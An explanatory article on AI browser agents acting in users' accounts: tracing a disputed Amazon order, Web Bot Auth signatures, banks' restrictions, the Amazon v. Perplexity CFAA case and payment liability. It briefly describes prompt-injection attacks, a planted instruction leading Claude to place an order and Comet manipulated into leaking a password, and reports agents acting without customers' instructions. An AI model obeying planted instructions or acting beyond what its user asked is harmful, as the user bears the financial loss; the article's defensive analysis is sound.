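A website has little information to distinguish Claude from the account holder. The requests come from the user's Chrome browser, at the user's usual internet address, first with a valid password and then with a valid cookie. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes the same problem with payments, where software that uses a customer's phone, internet address and login looks to the bank like the customer. One person quoted in the article had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his bank would flag their activity as not his.

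The site may still detect unusual behaviour, such as a form that fills instantly or a mouse that jumps between buttons. These are weak clues, because password managers also fill forms instantly, and some people with disabilities use software that moves the pointer for them. A cloud agent is easier to identify, since it usually connects from a data centre.

### A disputed order

Suppose a user approves an Amazon login at 10:02 so that Claude can check a delivery. At 10:40 a $380 coffee machine is ordered through the same account, and the user says they never asked for one.

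| Record | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password's item usage history | The user approved the Amazon login at 10:02 | Who placed the order |
| Saved Claude session | The user's request, and whether Claude opened the checkout | Why Claude did so, if it doesn't explain |
| Chrome's history | The checkout page opened at 10:39 | Whether Claude or the user opened it |
| Amazon's logs | The order came from the user's browser and signed-in session | Whether Claude or the user clicked the button |

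The saved session is the first place to look. If it shows Claude pressing the order button at 10:40, that is strong evidence that Claude placed the order. The request at the top shows whether the user asked for a coffee machine. If the user didn't, the pages and messages Claude read just before the checkout may contain a planted instruction.

If the session history shows nothing at 10:40, the user or someone else at the Mac may have placed the order in another tab. But the history may not include everything Claude did, so a gap doesn't rule Claude out. Anthropic may have a screenshot from its automatic checks, though Anthropic doesn't describe a way for users to retrieve one.

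The evidence is weaker if the order comes a week later, during another task, while the Amazon account is still signed in. The item usage history would have no entry for that day, so a user who checked only there might wrongly conclude that Claude wasn't involved.

Amazon can't see the Claude session, so the user would have to supply a copy, and Amazon would have to decide whether to believe it. It's worth saving the session and noting the order time before deleting anything.

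### How an agent could identify itself

Browsers identify themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text sent with every request. An agent could identify itself the same way, but any program can send any string. A criminal's bot could claim to be Claude, or an agent could use Chrome's name to avoid attention.

Web Bot Auth, a scheme that the internet company Cloudflare began promoting in 2025, replaces that claim with a digital signature:

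1. The agent's company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. Before the agent requests a page, its software signs parts of the request with the private key. These include the website's name and an expiry time.
3. The request carries the signature and the address where the public key can be found.
4. The website, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
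5. If the signature is valid, the website can allow the agent, limit it or refuse it.

The signature covers the website's name, so a dishonest site can't reuse it to impersonate the agent on another site. The expiry time limits how long the signature can be reused on the same site.

In the disputed order, a signature on the checkout request would give Amazon good evidence that an agent had sent it. It wouldn't show whether the user wanted a coffee machine, because an agent's signature is valid even if the agent was misled.

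The scheme suits cloud agents better than Claude in Chrome because a cloud company can keep the private key on its own servers. If Anthropic put one shared key into an extension on everyone's computer, someone would eventually extract it. Each copy of the extension would need its own key, or would have to ask Anthropic's servers for signatures. The extension would also have to sign only the requests Claude caused, even when the user is using the browser at the same time.

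OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Browserbase were among the early users of Web Bot Auth. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group on it. But in 2026, websites couldn't rely on agents to identify themselves. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported Amazon's complaint that Meta's Muse did not identify itself while browsing.

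The obstacle is partly commercial. A website that can recognise an agent can also block it, so an agent's maker may lose customers by identifying its agent honestly. Signatures are likely to spread faster where websites offer something in return, such as fewer security checks.

### How banks treated agents in 2026

*Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reports that major American banks were finding agents in customers' accounts by October 2026. In most cases the customer had given the agent a login and permission to use it. Most banks' guidelines still prohibit this, because they require customers to log in themselves. A bank can therefore treat a login as unauthorised even when the customer approved it.

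Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. 1Password hides the password from the agent, but it doesn't meet the requirement that the customer log in personally.

Mills also reported that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions from the customer. This claim needs some caution because it rests on unnamed sources, who also said that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. An action that looks independent to a bank may be something the customer requested. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

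The banks have this difficulty because their fraud checks assume a human is behind every session, an assumption noted in the Digital Transactions commentary *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). On the panel that American Banker covered, Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant raised the idea of a "know-your-agent" check, modeled on the identity checks that banks already make on customers. Athinathan also wanted banks to share information and weigh probabilities instead of relying only on yes-or-no rules.

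Most banks were allowing, or moving towards, read-only access for agents, similar to the access that budgeting apps such as Quicken already have. This is much better than a full login for a customer who only wants Claude to summarise their spending. If a customer uses a full login anyway, the bank may lock the account, and the customer would then have to explain that they had let an agent in.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

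The main American court case on agents in customers' accounts concerns Comet, the Perplexity browser that Zenity Labs manipulated into stealing a password. Comet's assistant could shop on Amazon while the customer was signed in. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

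Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that a customer can't give Perplexity permission that Amazon has refused. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's statement that a trespass is still unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick."

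Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat bullying and an attack on users' freedom to choose an assistant. On appeal, it argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have barred the assistant from customers' accounts while the case continued. The law firm Cooley's analysis, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), explains that the judge thought Amazon's refusal outweighed the customer's permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put the order on hold about a week later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

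On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Its reasoning turned on the word "access", as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out:

1. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation.
2. The court took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and read the law as applying to a person who does so, not to a software tool.
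3. Comet took screenshots on the customer's computer and sent them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers sent back instructions, and the customer's computer communicated with Amazon.
4. The customer had therefore accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help, and Perplexity had not.

The court said the case differed from an earlier one, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the assistant might not choose the best product or price. The court worried that Amazon's reading of the law "could expose users themselves to criminal liability". The EFF, a digital rights group that has long opposed broad uses of the CFAA, welcomed this point.

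On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin reported that Amazon was now relying on contract law more than hacking law. The case remained in the district court, with no final ruling on any of Amazon's claims.

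### What the ruling means for someone who uses an agent

The August ruling helps a person who lets Claude use their account through Chrome on a Mac. Claude in Chrome works much like Comet's assistant, in that requests to the website come from the user's own browser. The same reasoning should apply, at least in the states the Ninth Circuit covers.

The ruling is less reassuring for users of cloud agents. The court left open the possibility that a company itself accesses a website if its servers communicate directly with the site. Director runs in Browserbase's browser, so it differs from Comet on the fact that mattered most to the court. The result could also be different if the agent acted more independently.

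The ruling doesn't give anyone a right to use an agent on Amazon. Amazon can still block agents by technical means and argue that they breach its terms. It did both with Muse in September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers began to see a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta said Muse couldn't see passwords.

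Hiding the password might address that objection, but not Amazon's complaint that the agent doesn't identify itself. Amazon's message is broad enough to cover Claude if Amazon hasn't authorised it, so trying the Amazon order in 1Password's setup guide as a first test could put a long-standing account at risk. A small shop that permits agents would be a safer choice.

Other marketplaces have similar rules. Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools* reported that eBay had banned outside shopping agents from 20 February 2026, including bots that place orders without human review. Before giving an agent a login, users can check for such rules by searching the website's terms for "automated", "agent" and "robot".

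### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

In the United States, who bears the cost of the coffee machine depends largely on the customer's payment method, under rules that predate AI agents. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't decide this question.

Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The protection doesn't cover transfers made by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, even if that person exceeds their authority. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission.

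A bank could argue that Claude is in the same position as the co-worker. The customer could reply that software isn't a "person" and that 1Password never gave Claude the password. But if Claude is only a tool, the bank could say the customer made the transfer. Either of the bank's arguments could leave the customer with the loss when Claude simply makes a mistake.

A planted instruction makes the customer's case stronger. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access through fraud. But in a prompt injection attack, the attacker may trick the agent into using the password without ever obtaining it. It is unsettled whether this would legally count as the attacker's transfer or the customer's. The customer has a much stronger case if someone steals the password and uses it themselves.

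Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But the use isn't unauthorised if the buyer had "apparent" authority, which roughly means that the cardholder's conduct made the buyer seem authorised. An agent may meet that test if the cardholder deliberately gave it access to the account. Cardholders can separately dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, normally by writing to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement.

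Anthropic holds users responsible for purchases Claude makes, so recovering the money from the company may be difficult. The shop may also insist that it has a valid contract. The federal E-SIGN Act allows an electronic agent to form a contract if its action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind, but the Act does not specify when a misled agent's action meets that condition.

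The quickest solution is probably to cancel the coffee machine order or return the machine. If the shop refuses, the user should contact the card issuer promptly and explain that an agent had access to the account. Claiming that a stranger placed the order would be dishonest, and the saved session could contradict it. If an agent has made a payment from a bank account, the user should also tell the bank in writing that the agent no longer has permission, because under Regulation E that notice can determine who pays for any later transfers.
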